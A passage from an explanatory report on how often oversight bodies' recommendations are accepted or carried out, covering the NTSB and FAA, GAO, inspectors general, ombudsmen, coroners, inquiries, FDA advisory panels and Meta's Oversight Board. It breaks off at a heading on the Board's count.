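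The journalists found the word "cost" in the correspondence on 90 of the recommendations to the FAA with unacceptable responses, and a reference to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told them that the agency has to justify the cost of a new rule.

### The Washington midair collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport and fell into the Potomac River. All 67 people on board died. It was the deadliest air disaster in the United States since 2001.

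The helicopter was using Route 4, which passed close to the approach to one of the airport's runways. Some years earlier, an airliner had come within 200 feet of a helicopter and abandoned its landing. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, that near miss led to a working group on helicopter traffic, which recommended that the FAA move or remove Route 4. The FAA did neither. The NTSB's probable cause for the collision included the FAA's failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision near the airport.

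In March 2025, early in its investigation of the crash, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA to keep helicopters off a stretch of Route 4 when other aircraft were using the runways that the route endangered. The NTSB says the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately, and the FAA closed that stretch. In January 2026 the FAA issued an interim rule restricting traffic there.

It is less clear how much of this the recommendations caused. The FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* shows that the agency restricted helicopters over that part of the river in January 2025, some weeks before the NTSB's advice. The recommendations may have turned a temporary measure into a lasting one, but the FAA had already acted because of the crash. Although the FAA acted fast, the NTSB closed only one urgent aviation recommendation as acceptable in all of 2025, so at least one of these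 two had not reached that status by the end of the year.

The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 with 50 more recommendations, and progress on these has been much slower. The most contested recommendation concerns ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In shows pilots the positions of other aircraft broadcasting theirs. Aircraft in crowded airspace must already have ADS-B Out but not ADS-B In. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that ADS-B In could have alerted the airline pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*.

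The FAA had turned down a narrower version of this idea before, when the NTSB asked for such systems on charter and commuter aircraft. According to The Air Current, a trade publication, the FAA first agreed that the technology helps safety but preferred voluntary adoption to a rule that could take years. In 2022 the NTSB replied that this was not enough. Almost a year and a half later the FAA said it would not pursue any further ADS-B requirements, and it repeated this in 2024.

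On 27 July 2026, six months after the NTSB issued the 50 recommendations, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps. She credited Congress with historic steps but criticised it for leaving for its summer recess without a final bill (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

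The NTSB's grades for the FAA's responses to 33 recommendations came out in September, and the NTSB judged 11 of the responses unacceptable. The FAA had not said whether it would write a rule requiring ADS-B In, though its administrator, Bryan Bedford, had told Reuters in July that it could do so without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. In its defence, the FAA said, among other things, that it was reviewing helicopter routes in six cities and had completed reviews in four more. The FAA has not necessarily carried out the other 22 recommendations, since the NTSB also grades plans as acceptable. If nothing else had changed since December 2025, the 11 would raise the FAA's total of open unacceptable responses from 60 to 71.

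The FAA would not commit itself, so the NTSB and the victims' families turned to Congress, which can make the recommendations mandatory. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but in the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under fast-track rules. In February the NTSB (2026) told House leaders that a rival House bill, the ALERT Act, would not implement many of the board's recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. In April the House passed a broad aviation safety bill by 396 votes to 10, and the two chambers then spent months trying to reconcile their versions.

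Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a deal on 17 November 2026 to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. Lawmakers had still not settled what to require of the military. This was a large omission because the Army helicopter had been flying without ADS-B Out that night for security reasons, even though it was only on a training flight. Cruz thought Congress could pass the bill before the end of the year.

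## Implementation within a set time: government auditors and inspectors general

The NTSB's 82% figure excludes open recommendations. GAO publishes the share of each cohort of recommendations that agencies implement by a fixed deadline, so any still open at that point count as not implemented. Inspectors general, who work inside the agencies, have thousands of outstanding recommendations but no comparable rate.

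### How GAO calculates its rate

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025 gives the share of recommendations made in fiscal year 2020 that agencies had implemented by 30 September 2025. Fiscal year 2020 ran from October 2019 to September 2020, so agencies had between five and almost six years to act, depending on when GAO made the recommendation.

GAO counts a recommendation as implemented only after its staff verify that the agency's actions carry it out. Staff may interview officials, read the agency's documents, search its databases or ask its inspector general. GAO gives no credit for partial work, so a recommendation that an agency has nearly finished implementing by the deadline counts the same as one it rejected.

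Recommendations implemented after the deadline don't count either. In 2016 GAO reported that people with federal student loans, especially in the Pacific time zone, had trouble reaching the call centres of the companies that manage their loans. It recommended that the Department of Education set a minimum standard for call-centre hours, which the department did in October 2024. In October 2014 GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, include tax breaks in a public inventory of federal programmes. OMB did so in January 2025. GAO listed both changes among its achievements for 2025, but they came too late to improve its implementation rate for the years when it made the recommendations.

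### From four years to five

Until fiscal year 2024, GAO gave agencies four years to implement its recommendations. The table lists GAO's published implementation rates and the year of the recommendations each rate covers under GAO's definition.

| Rate for fiscal year | Recommendations made in fiscal year | Window | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016 | Four years | 77% |
| 2021 | 2017 | Four years | 76% |
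| 2022 | 2018 | Four years | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | Four years | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | Four years | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | Five years | 77% |

GAO attributed the change to government problems that have become more complex and often involve several agencies, which makes recommendations take longer to implement. Its past data also suggested that agencies keep implementing recommendations after the fourth year, with an implied rate of 70% after four years and 74% after five.

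The 70% and 77% figures cover the same set of recommendations, counted after four years and after five. The rise reflects what agencies finished in the fifth year, not a recovery in the implementation rate. In September 2020, for example, GAO recommended that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) explain in the guide to one of its grant programmes how to report suspected fraud. FEMA published the updated guide in January 2025, too late for the four-year count but in time for the five-year one.

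A fairer test would compare the 2020 recommendations with earlier ones after the same five years. If each earlier set gained the average four percentage points in its fifth year, those sets reached between 79% and 81%. On that rough estimate, agencies did slightly worse on the 2020 recommendations than on any of the four previous sets, even though the 2020 set gained more than usual in its fifth year. The pandemic may be part of the reason, since it began halfway through fiscal year 2020.

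GAO disclosed the new window wherever it published the new rate, and a longer window is reasonable if the work takes longer. But GAO made the change right after its lowest result in the series and kept its target at 80%, which is easier to reach with an extra year. It still missed the target by three percentage points, and it set the same target for 2026. GAO's web page on recommendations still uses the four-year window.

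GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports a different 77%, for GAO's work since 2011 on duplication among federal programmes and other ways to save money. By March 2026, Congress and federal agencies had fully or partially addressed 1,662 of 2,148 items. Counting only the fully addressed items, which excludes 124 partially addressed ones, the rate is 72%. Neither rate uses a common deadline, so the newest items count alongside those from 2011.

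### Priority recommendations and letters to agency heads

GAO marks some unimplemented recommendations as priorities because they could save a lot of money, improve major decisions, or prevent fraud and mismanagement. Each year it writes to the heads of most large agencies about these recommendations. In fiscal year 2025 it sent 31 such letters, and for the first time it also wrote to the chief financial and chief information officers of some agencies.

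Agencies' progress on these priority recommendations varies widely. The Department of State had 13 in April 2025 and had implemented six by September 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security had 39 in May 2025. By July 2026 it had implemented five, and GAO had dropped two as no longer valid. GAO then added seven, which brought the total back to 39.

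The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, closed three of its eight priority recommendations in a year but received six new ones, the news site Legis1 (2026) reported. In another article, Legis1 reported that NASA had made no progress over the past year on four of its priority recommendations, including making the costs of its Artemis Moon programme more transparent and managing cybersecurity risks. GAO raised this in a letter to NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, according to *GAO Urges NASA Action on Operational Oversight Reported in 2025* (Bennet, 2026).

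These results can't be fairly compared with the general rate of 77%. GAO chooses priorities from the recommendations that agencies have not yet implemented, and agencies have usually already implemented the easy ones. This selection also makes it hard to judge whether the letters work. Without a letter, an agency might have done nothing about a difficult recommendation, or it might have implemented it anyway.

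GAO estimated that the government could gain between $132 billion and $251 billion if agencies and Congress acted on all the recommendations open in October 2025. It also simulated higher annual implementation rates and found that an extra ten percentage points could be worth billions of dollars in a typical year. GAO has an interest in a high estimate, but these figures suggest that the unimplemented quarter of its recommendations is not all trivial.

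### What inspectors general mean by resolved and closed

An inspector general's audit reports go first to the department, which must make a formal "management decision" on each finding, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) explains. In it, officials say whether they agree and what they will do.

Inspectors general commonly call a recommendation "resolved" once they and the department have agreed on a plan, and "closed" once the department has carried it out. Suppose an inspector general finds that former employees can still log in to a payroll system, and recommends cancelling accounts on the day employees leave. They agree that the department will install software to do this next year. The recommendation is now resolved, although former employees can still log in. The inspector general should close it only when the software is running and the department has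 supplied evidence that it works.

A high resolution rate is therefore closer to an acceptance rate than to an implementation rate. HUD, for instance, had completed only 78% of the payment-card recommendations when its inspector general checked. Closure is better evidence of implementation, but inspectors general also close recommendations that are no longer relevant or that the department will never accept. The term "final action" can also mislead, because the Inspector General Act defines it as the completion of everything that management decided was necessary. If management decides that nothing is necessary, that decision counts as final action.

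Every six months, inspectors general report to Congress on the serious problems they found, the recommendations they made and the earlier recommendations that their department has not implemented. They must give the report to the head of the department by 30 April or 31 October. Department officials may not edit the report, but they can delay it. The department has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 days to publish it.

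### A backlog without a rate

There appears to be no government-wide implementation rate for inspectors general's recommendations, but their shared public database listed 12,413 open recommendations in June 2026. About 3,000 were less than a year old, about 6,000 were between one and five years old, and about 2,000 were older.

Some backlog is normal, because auditors keep making recommendations and agencies need time to act on them. GAO alone had more than 4,800 open recommendations in May 2023. A backlog also can't be converted into a rate without knowing how many recommendations the auditor has issued. For example, two inspectors general might each have 100 open recommendations, but one has issued 1,000 and the other 120. If the departments implemented all the rest, their implementation rates are 90% and 17%.

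The age of the backlog is more informative. A department might reasonably need two years to replace a computer system, but a recommendation that has been open for more than five years has probably stalled. The department may lack the money, need a new law or have quietly decided not to act. In other cases, the programme has changed so much that the recommendation no longer applies, but nobody has closed it.

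### The lists that agencies must publish

The Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act, which became law in January 2019, requires agencies to report every year on their old recommendations, but not to implement them. *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, sets out the requirements. With its annual budget request, each agency must list every public recommendation from GAO or its inspector general that has been open for more than a year. It must give a timetable for each one it intends to implement and a detailed justification for each one it rejects. It must also explain any differences between its list and the auditors' records.

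The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has one of the longest lists of open recommendations. At the end of September 2025, HHS counted 767 that had been open for more than a year, 324 from GAO and 443 from its inspector general. About 40% had been open for five years or more, and the oldest dated from July 2002. HHS says the oldest recommendations often need new laws, more money or drastic changes to a programme.

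During the year, HHS closed 188 old recommendations, while another 191 reached one year old and joined the list. It therefore closed only about a fifth of the 973 recommendations that were on the list at some point in the year. The department's totals are slightly inconsistent. It started the year with 782, and adding 191 and subtracting 188 gives 785, not 767.

HHS labels 66% of the 767 recommendations "In Progress" and the rest "Awaiting Disposition". The second group includes recommendations that HHS believes it has implemented, pending the auditors' agreement, and others that it never accepted, so treating them all as nearly done would overstate how much HHS has implemented. Auditors closed another 26 recommendations as unimplemented during the year because HHS disagreed with them or they were out of date.

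A list can also meet the law's requirements but give the reader very little information. POGO counted the Department of Justice among the few agencies that complied fully with the law by fiscal year 2022. The department's *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding GAO and OIG Recommendations* (2026), dated 23 March, includes a timetable for each recommendation the department means to implement. But for 34 of the first 36 GAO recommendations listed, the timetable is the same sentence, stating that the responsible office "plans to fully implement this recommendation in FY 2026".

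These 34 recommendations have little else in common. One, from July 2015, is for the Drug Enforcement Administration to write better guidance for drug distributors on reporting suspicious orders. Others concern the facial recognition systems that federal agents use, data on missing or murdered Indigenous women, and a national strategy against child exploitation. The department is unlikely to have worked out a separate timetable for each and arrived at the same year every time. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, so the department's next list should show how many of these plans it carried out.

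The two exceptions are more informative because they gave explanations that an outsider can check or dispute. The Bureau of Prisons thought it had finished work on a reliable way to calculate staffing levels, and had been waiting since September 2025 for GAO to reply. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives refused to set up a new way of sharing data on guns recovered in Mexico, saying it already shared what it could.

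Compliance with the law was poor at first. POGO examined 19 major agencies and found that by fiscal year 2022 only four met all three requirements. Ten met some, and five, including the Department of Defense, met none. GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023) examined the lists that 24 agencies submitted with their fiscal year 2024 budgets. Twenty agencies generally listed their open recommendations and described the status of each, and 16 generally followed the rules on publishing the list on time and sending copies to the auditors. This may reflect some improvement, but GAO checked fewer elements of the law than POGO did. GAO also found that some agencies described in detail what they had done, while others wrote only that work was progressing.

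Some agencies told GAO they found the law confusing, so GAO made two recommendations to OMB, which issues the instructions for budget requests. It asked OMB to clarify the requirements, which OMB did in July 2024. It also asked OMB to encourage agencies to copy good practices, such as publishing the list as a sortable spreadsheet. OMB replied that these practices were suggestions and that the law did not require them. As of April 2026, the second recommendation was still open, almost three years after GAO made it.

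### Dismissals and staff cuts since January 2025

Since January 2025 President Trump has fired 11 of the 13 inspectors general of Cabinet departments. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve the federal government, found that by the end of May 2026 the average inspector general's office in these departments had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The Treasury's office had lost 31%, Education's 28% and HUD's 25%.

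In the six months to March 2026, the offices also issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer reports on investigations of individuals than in a typical half-year between 2020 and 2024. The Education Department's inspector general issued 66% fewer audit reports. Investigative reports fell most, by 54% to 59%, at the three offices with the deepest staff cuts, which suggests that the loss of staff was a major cause. The Partnership points out that inspectors general can choose whether to open most investigations, so they cut these first when staff leave.

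Some of the fall may be temporary. A government shutdown lasted for 43 days of that half-year, nearly a quarter of it, and probably delayed many audits. The counts also treat every report as equal, whether it reviews a single office or a national programme, although the Partnership sees little reason to think that inspectors general have switched to fewer, larger audits.

The six-monthly reports to Congress for the period to September 2025 also took longer to reach the public, an average of 106 days compared with 53 in earlier years. The shutdown probably explains part of that delay. The next set came out at about the usual speed, except for the Department of Homeland Security's report, which had still not appeared by mid-August 2026. The department's report for the period to September 2025 had taken nine months.

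The effect on older recommendations is harder to establish because the Partnership counted new reports and did not measure follow-up. A smaller office has fewer people to check whether a department has finished its work. It may leave completed recommendations open for longer, which would make implementation look worse than it is, or close unfinished ones on the department's word, which would make it look better. If inspectors general make fewer new recommendations, the backlog will tend to shrink even if departments implement no more than before.

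GAO is shrinking as well. It had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025, and its budget request for 2027 would pay for 3,210, about 10% fewer. Its last permanent head, Gene Dodaro, finished his 15-year term in December 2025, and an acting head has run it since. In fiscal year 2026, GAO issued 663 reports and other products, almost as many as the 671 issued the year before, but the number of new recommendations fell 36%, from 1,833 to 1,173. Because of the five-year window, GAO will not publish an implementation rate for those recommendations until after September 2031.

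## Acceptance by the recipient: ombudsmen, coroners, parliamentary committees and expert panels

GAO gives credit only for work that its staff have checked. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, publishes an acceptance rate based on favourable replies. The overall rate was 72% for cases closed in 2024, but the rate for the most important proposals was much lower.

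### What the European Ombudsman counts

The European Ombudsman can propose a solution that would settle a complaint quickly. If she finds maladministration, she can make a formal recommendation. She can also suggest improvements to an institution's general practice, usually when she closes the case. Her *Annual Report 2025* defines the acceptance rate as positive replies divided by all solutions, recommendations and suggestions. Institutions have up to six months to follow up on suggestions, so the rate published for each year covers cases closed the year before.

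In the cases closed in 2024, institutions accepted 89% of solution proposals and 78% of suggestions. The overall rate was 72%, so they must have accepted less than 72% of formal recommendations. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026) confirms that all three percentages come from the same set of 97 proposals, of which institutions accepted 70. It describes the responses to recommendations as "disappointing" but gives no acceptance rate for them.

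The missing acceptance rate for recommendations depends on how many of the 97 proposals were recommendations. If 20 were, institutions must have accepted at least 60 of the other 77 proposals, so they accepted at most 10 recommendations, or 50%. If 30 were, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 60%.

An earlier report, the European Ombudsman's *Putting it Right?*, has the full breakdown for cases closed in 2019.

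| Type of proposal | Made | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Suggestions | 83 | 77 | 93% |
| Formal recommendations | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Total | 118 | 93 | 79% |

The European Commission accepted 3 of the 13 recommendations it received, while the other institutions accepted 7 of 12. The Ombudsman says this is because positions have often hardened by the time an inquiry finds maladministration. This is especially true of requests for documents, because the institution has usually refused twice before the Ombudsman becomes involved.

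Easy cases also tend to be settled before that stage. In 2019 institutions settled 178 cases without waiting for a proposal. Of the 405 inquiries the Ombudsman closed in 2025, 63% ended with the institution settling the matter or with at least a partial solution, and only 17 ended in a finding of maladministration. Institutions can therefore be fairly cooperative overall even if they accept a low share of recommendations. The NTSB's figures similarly leave out safety improvements made before it recommends anything.

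The 2019 percentages are sensitive to counting rules and to individual inquiries. When an institution rejected a solution and the Ombudsman followed it with a recommendation, her office counted only the recommendation. This happened once, and counting the rejected solution too would have lowered the rate for solutions from 60% to 55%. One inquiry, into Commission staff who leave for jobs in the private sector, produced 25 of the 83 suggestions and four of the six rejections.

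### Replies, promises and refusals

The Ombudsman's own staff decide whether a reply is positive. Anas Ambri, a journalist at The New Arab, asked the office for the data behind its acceptance rates. The office sent him a table of its internal assessments, some of them still pending (Ambri 2024, *Source data used to calculate acceptance rate of Ombudsman's recommendations*). It had left out six cases from 2023 in which it had made a recommendation or proposed a solution but had not finished the inquiry.

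People can disagree about whether a reply counts as positive. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission had broken parts of its own law-making rules when it rushed out proposals on farming, migrant smuggling and companies' sustainability reporting. She recommended that it apply the rules predictably and keep urgent law-making transparent, evidence-based and inclusive. The Commission's promises included holding targeted consultations on urgent proposals and publishing the supporting evidence within three months of adopting them. Anjinho welcomed the reply as constructive overall, but the complainants thought the commitments were not clear or concrete enough to guarantee anything.

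A refusal is not always final either. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to create a specific procedure for appointing its secretary-general, its most senior civil servant. The Commission refused, but in late 2019 it advertised the post and set a timetable, as she had recommended.

The Commission has been less flexible about dangerous chemicals. Companies need its authorisation to keep using certain substances. The Commission has three months to prepare a draft decision, but it took 14.5 months on average, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman* (2026). The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission review its internal procedures and promptly dismiss applications that lack the necessary information. The Commission did not address the first recommendation and did not accept the second. By contrast, the EU's cybersecurity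 agency paid a Spanish company €2,500 after the Ombudsman recommended compensation because the agency had ignored the company's questions about a tender.

### A ten-point fall and some mislabelled years

The Ombudsman's acceptance rate was 90% for cases closed in 2014 and 83% for those closed in 2015. It was 81% for 2017, 79% for 2019, 81% for 2022 and 82% for 2023, then fell to 72% for 2024, well below the office's target of 80%. In cases the office classed as being of public importance, the rate fell further, from 83% to 67%.

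Ten more positive replies would have kept the overall rate at 82%, and one inquiry can easily produce ten proposals. With numbers this small, a single bad year doesn't establish that EU institutions have become less willing to accept proposals.

The fall was also easy to miss because the European Ombudsman's office, in its press release on the 2025 annual report, left out the 72% and did not mention how recommendations had fared. It listed the 89% and the 78% among its results for 2025, although they cover cases closed in 2024. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* (2026) then described the acceptance rate for "solutions and recommendations" as high. The European Parliament's petitions committee also got the year wrong. In February 2026 it gave the acceptance rate for 2024 as 82% and called this a slight improvement, but that figure is for cases closed in 2023 (75 of 92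 proposals).

### English councils

Local councils in England appear to comply far more often. They acted on formal recommendations in 99.9% of cases in 2025–26, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*. This ombudsman investigates complaints about council services such as housing, social care and support for children with special needs.

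The 99.9% appears to measure how often councils provided remedies they had already agreed to. In an earlier year, when the rate was 99.7%, the trade publication Local Government Lawyer reported that in the ten remaining cases the ombudsman was not satisfied that the council had provided "the agreed remedy". If the rate excludes remedies that councils never agreed to, it is similar to the UN Joint Inspection Unit's 75%, which covers only accepted recommendations, though the councils' record is much better than that of the UN organisations.

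Compliance is lower if late remedies are excluded. In 2025–26, councils carried out the agreed action late more than 750 times. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Councils compounding residents’ concerns by failing to deliver improvements on time*, which summarises an earlier annual review, reports that 20.8% of remedies were late, so fewer than 80% were on time. Nearly 60% of the authorities that owed a remedy had been late at least once.

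Most of the ombudsman's recommendations cost councils little. Remedies for individuals include apologies, refunds of fees and new assessments for services that the council should have provided. The ombudsman also asks councils to change how they work. In one year it made 4,907 recommendations for individuals and 2,412 to improve services, Local Government Lawyer reported. Councils complied in 99.3% of cases that year, so they must have carried out nearly all of the service improvements.

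Councils also have less room than ministers to dispute an ombudsman's findings. English courts have held that a council must accept findings of fault unless it successfully challenges them in court, although it can still refuse the remedy. If a council does not comply, the ombudsman says so on its website and may issue a report or open a new investigation, which is rarely worth risking over a payment of a few hundred pounds.

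### When a minister may say no: the Bradley judgment

The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about UK government departments, has had less success when a remedy would cost billions. In 2006 the Ombudsman, Ann Abraham, reported on people who had lost much of their pension when their employers' schemes collapsed. She found that official leaflets had been misleading about how safe such pensions were, and recommended that the government consider restoring what the members had lost, using public money if necessary. The government rejected both her main findings and the recommendation.

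Henry Bradley and other scheme members took the government to court. In *R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that the Ombudsman's findings do not bind a minister, but that a minister needs cogent reasons to reject one. Preferring his own view is not enough, even if that view is reasonable. The court decided that the minister had no cogent reasons for rejecting the finding about the leaflets.

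The judgment makes it harder for ministers to reject a finding of maladministration, but they can still accept the finding and refuse the remedy, provided the refusal is otherwise lawful. In the Bradley case, the government had already made a concession before the appeal judgment. In December 2007, under pressure from Parliament and campaigners, it extended a rescue scheme to cover 90% of the pensions that members had built up.

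### The women's state pension case

The Pensions Act 1995 provided for women's state pension age to rise from 60 to 65, the same as men's. Many women born in the 1950s said nobody had told them in time to change their plans. In 2021 the Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions should have begun writing to them individually about 28 months earlier.

The Ombudsman's final report, in March 2024, recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 for distress and for the lost chance to make informed decisions. It did not find that the delay had caused the women direct financial loss. Paying every woman born in the 1950s would have cost between £3.5 billion and £10.5 billion. The department had indicated that it would not comply, so the Ombudsman took the unusual step of asking Parliament to intervene.

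In December 2024 Liz Kendall, then the Work and Pensions Secretary, accepted that the department had been guilty of maladministration and apologised for the delay, but refused to pay compensation. She argued that most of the women already knew the pension age was rising, that earlier letters would have made little difference because many people don't read or remember such letters, and that a flat payment would be unfair to taxpayers.

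This is close to the position Bradley leaves open. Kendall accepted the finding of fault, but she disputed how much harm the fault had done and what the government should do about it. Campaigners challenged her reasons in the High Court. In November 2025, shortly before the hearing, her successor, Pat McFadden, told MPs he would retake the decision because officials had not shown Kendall a 2007 evaluation of the department's pension letters. The campaigners withdrew their case. On 29 January 2026 McFadden announced the same result, an apology but no compensation.

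An adoption rate that weights all recommendations equally would count this refusal, with billions of pounds at stake, the same as a refusal to apologise to one person.

### Select committees

Select committees of the House of Commons monitor government departments. The government has promised to reply to their reports within two months, but it need not follow the recommendations. These tend to concern policy, so they are a better test of how governments treat ambitious advice.

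The best-known study, Meghan Benton and Meg Russell's *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), examined seven committees from 1997 to 2010. Benton and Russell coded a sample of recommendations by how large a change each would require, compared them with the government's written replies, and then looked for evidence of what the government later did. They also interviewed people who had worked on or with the committees.

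The government accepted about 40% of the committees' recommendations and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often, but roughly a third of those calling for significant change also succeeded. It is difficult to know how much of this change the committees caused, since they may take up ideas that ministers or campaigners already favour.

Benton and Russell thought that counting recommendations missed much of the committees' influence. Officials reported preparing policies more carefully because a committee might later question them in public. A committee can also reveal evidence or broker a compromise between departments, even if the government formally accepts none of its recommendations.

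Their results fit the contrast between the councils' small remedies and the women's pension claim. Cheap or modest requests are more likely to succeed. The evidence that remedies for individuals do better than general reforms is much weaker. English councils carry out nearly all of both. In 2019, EU institutions accepted 93% of the Ombudsman's suggestions, which usually concerned general practice, but only 60% of her solutions to particular complaints. There were only ten solutions, so the gap may be partly chance, but it does not favour individual remedies. Acceptance seems to depend more on the size of the change and how firmly the recipient has already committed to a position than on whether the advice concerns one person or thousands.

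### Coroners' reports

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If a coroner's investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a report to any person or organisation that may have the power to reduce that risk. The recipient has 56 days to reply and must either describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing.

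Many recipients appear not to meet even this modest duty. In *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines*, France and colleagues (2023) reviewed nearly 3,900 coroners' reports published between 2013 and early 2022 and identified about 700 in which medicines had played a part. The coroners should have received 1,245 replies to those reports, but the researchers could not find 630 of them (51%) on the judiciary's website, where reports and replies normally appear.

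Fewer than half the recipients may have ignored the coroner, because the judiciary may not have published every reply and some recipients may have acted without replying. Recipients face no fine for failing to answer, but the Chief Coroner, who leads the coroner service, has more recently begun to publish the names of organisations that do not respond.

Even a full set of replies would not produce an implementation rate, because coroners describe a danger and generally leave the remedy to the recipient. Suppose a coroner reports that a hospital ward missed a patient's worsening condition because it had too few nurses at night. The hospital could hire more nurses, buy monitoring equipment or move the sickest patients elsewhere, and someone would have to judge whether its choice was good enough. The coroner has no duty to make that judgment and has normally finished with the case by then.

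### Public inquiries

British governments set up public inquiries after disasters and scandals. The Inquiries Act 2005 allows an inquiry to compel witnesses to give evidence, but the Act does not require the government to respond to the recommendations. An inquiry usually closes once it has reported, so unlike the NTSB or GAO, it cannot follow up on its recommendations.

Other bodies seldom follow up public inquiries. In *How Public Inquiries Can Lead to Change*, Emma Norris and Marcus Shepheard (2017) of the Institute for Government, a think tank, examined 68 inquiries held since 1990 and found that select committees had fully followed up only six.

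A government can accept recommendations long before it carries them out. In February 2025 the UK government accepted all the recommendations from the second phase of the Grenfell Tower inquiry, nine of them only "in principle". About half of the inquiry's recommendations were still unfinished in September 2026. The inquiry also proposed that the government keep a public record of recommendations from inquiries, coroners and select committees, showing what it had done about each or why it had refused. Such a record would make it possible to calculate adoption rates that nobody can calculate reliably now.

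### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on difficult questions, such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It does not have to follow their votes, but it must still make a decision on the drug, so an outsider can usually see whether it agreed with the panel.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, by Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019), compared committee votes with FDA decisions for 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22% of them. In three-quarters of those disagreements, it was more restrictive than the committee, for instance by declining to approve a drug that the experts had supported.

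In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, Daval and colleagues (2023) studied the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched the vote in 88% of cases. For new drugs, the FDA followed favorable votes more often than unfavorable ones. It approved 97% of the drugs that the experts had backed and about a third of those that they had voted against.

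The two studies' results therefore differ on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers. This may be partly because the researchers treated decisions as final at different points. The FDA often turns a drug down at first and approves it after the company submits more evidence, so the same drug could count as a refusal or an approval depending on when the researchers recorded the decision.

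The FDA's most notorious disagreement with an advisory committee was over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm. In November 2020 the committee voted on whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked when a second had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on the separate ground that it reduced a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Three committee members then resigned.

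Agreement in the other cases doesn't necessarily mean the committees changed the FDA's mind. The experts see much of the same evidence as the agency's own scientists, and receive those scientists' analysis before the meeting, so the FDA would often have reached the same conclusion without them. The FDA also has considerable freedom over which drugs to put before a committee, so it can keep a high rate of agreement with its advisers while consulting them less. Daval and colleagues found that it held 50 meetings of its human drug committees in 2012 but only 18 in 2021.

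## Partial implementation and reported progress: Meta and the Oversight Board

Meta's responses to its Oversight Board are harder to score than the FDA's decisions on drugs, because Meta carries out many recommendations only in part and works on others for years. According to Turner, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by 31 December 2025. That month the Board announced that Meta had implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. But in its August 2025 breakdown, the Board had evidence of full implementation for only 19%.

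### Two grading systems

In its public table *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta gives each recommendation a commitment label, which shows what Meta has agreed to do, and a status label, which shows how far it has got.

| Label | Type | What Meta means by it |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing Fully | Commitment | Meta agrees, and has done or will do all of it |
| Implementing in Part | Commitment | Meta agrees with the overall aim, and has done or will do related work |
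| Assessing Feasibility | Commitment | Meta is studying whether to act |
| Work Meta Already Does | Commitment | Meta thinks its existing practice is enough |
| No Further Action | Commitment | Meta will not do it |
| In Progress | Status | Meta is still working on its response and will report again |
| Complete | Status | Meta has done all or part of it, in line with its response, and will not report again |
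| No Further Updates | Status | Meta has refused, or says it already does this |

"Complete" therefore means that Meta has done what it said it would do, which may be much less than the Board asked. If a recommendation has four parts and Meta promises to do only one, it can mark the whole recommendation complete after doing that one. The World Bank's old ratings of its managers' own action plans had the same weakness. "In Progress" includes recommendations that Meta is still assessing and has not agreed to follow.

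The Oversight Board grades Meta separately, as it explains in *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. A committee of Board members first rates Meta's response. The response is "comprehensive" if Meta has addressed every part of the recommendation, given a concrete timeline and committed to action, and "somewhat comprehensive" if it has done two of the three. The committee then tracks what Meta does, using both public information and Meta's internal data. It recognises full or partial implementation only when published information demonstrates it. Many recommendations also include a test that Meta must meet before the Board will consider the recommendation implemented.

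### The Board's count

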